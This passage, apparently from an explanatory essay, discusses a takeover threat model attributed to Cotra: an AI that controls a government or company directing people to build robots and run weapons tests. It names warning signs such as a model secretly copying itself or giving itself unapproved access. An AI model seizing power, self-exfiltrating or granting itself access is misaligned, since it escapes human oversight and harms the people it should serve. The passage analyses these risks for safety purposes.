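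But an AI that already controlled a government or a large company could order people to build the robots and run the experiments. Cotra expects AI systems to want their physical work automated whether or not they have taken over by then. The nine months of weapons tests would still happen, but the officials who could have stopped them would be taking instructions from the AI or from the people using it. Slow experiments offer the most protection against an AI that needs a new invention to gain power. If an AI gains power first, the useful warnings would have to come from inside AI companies and computer networks, such as signs that a model has secretly copied itself or given itself unapproved access.
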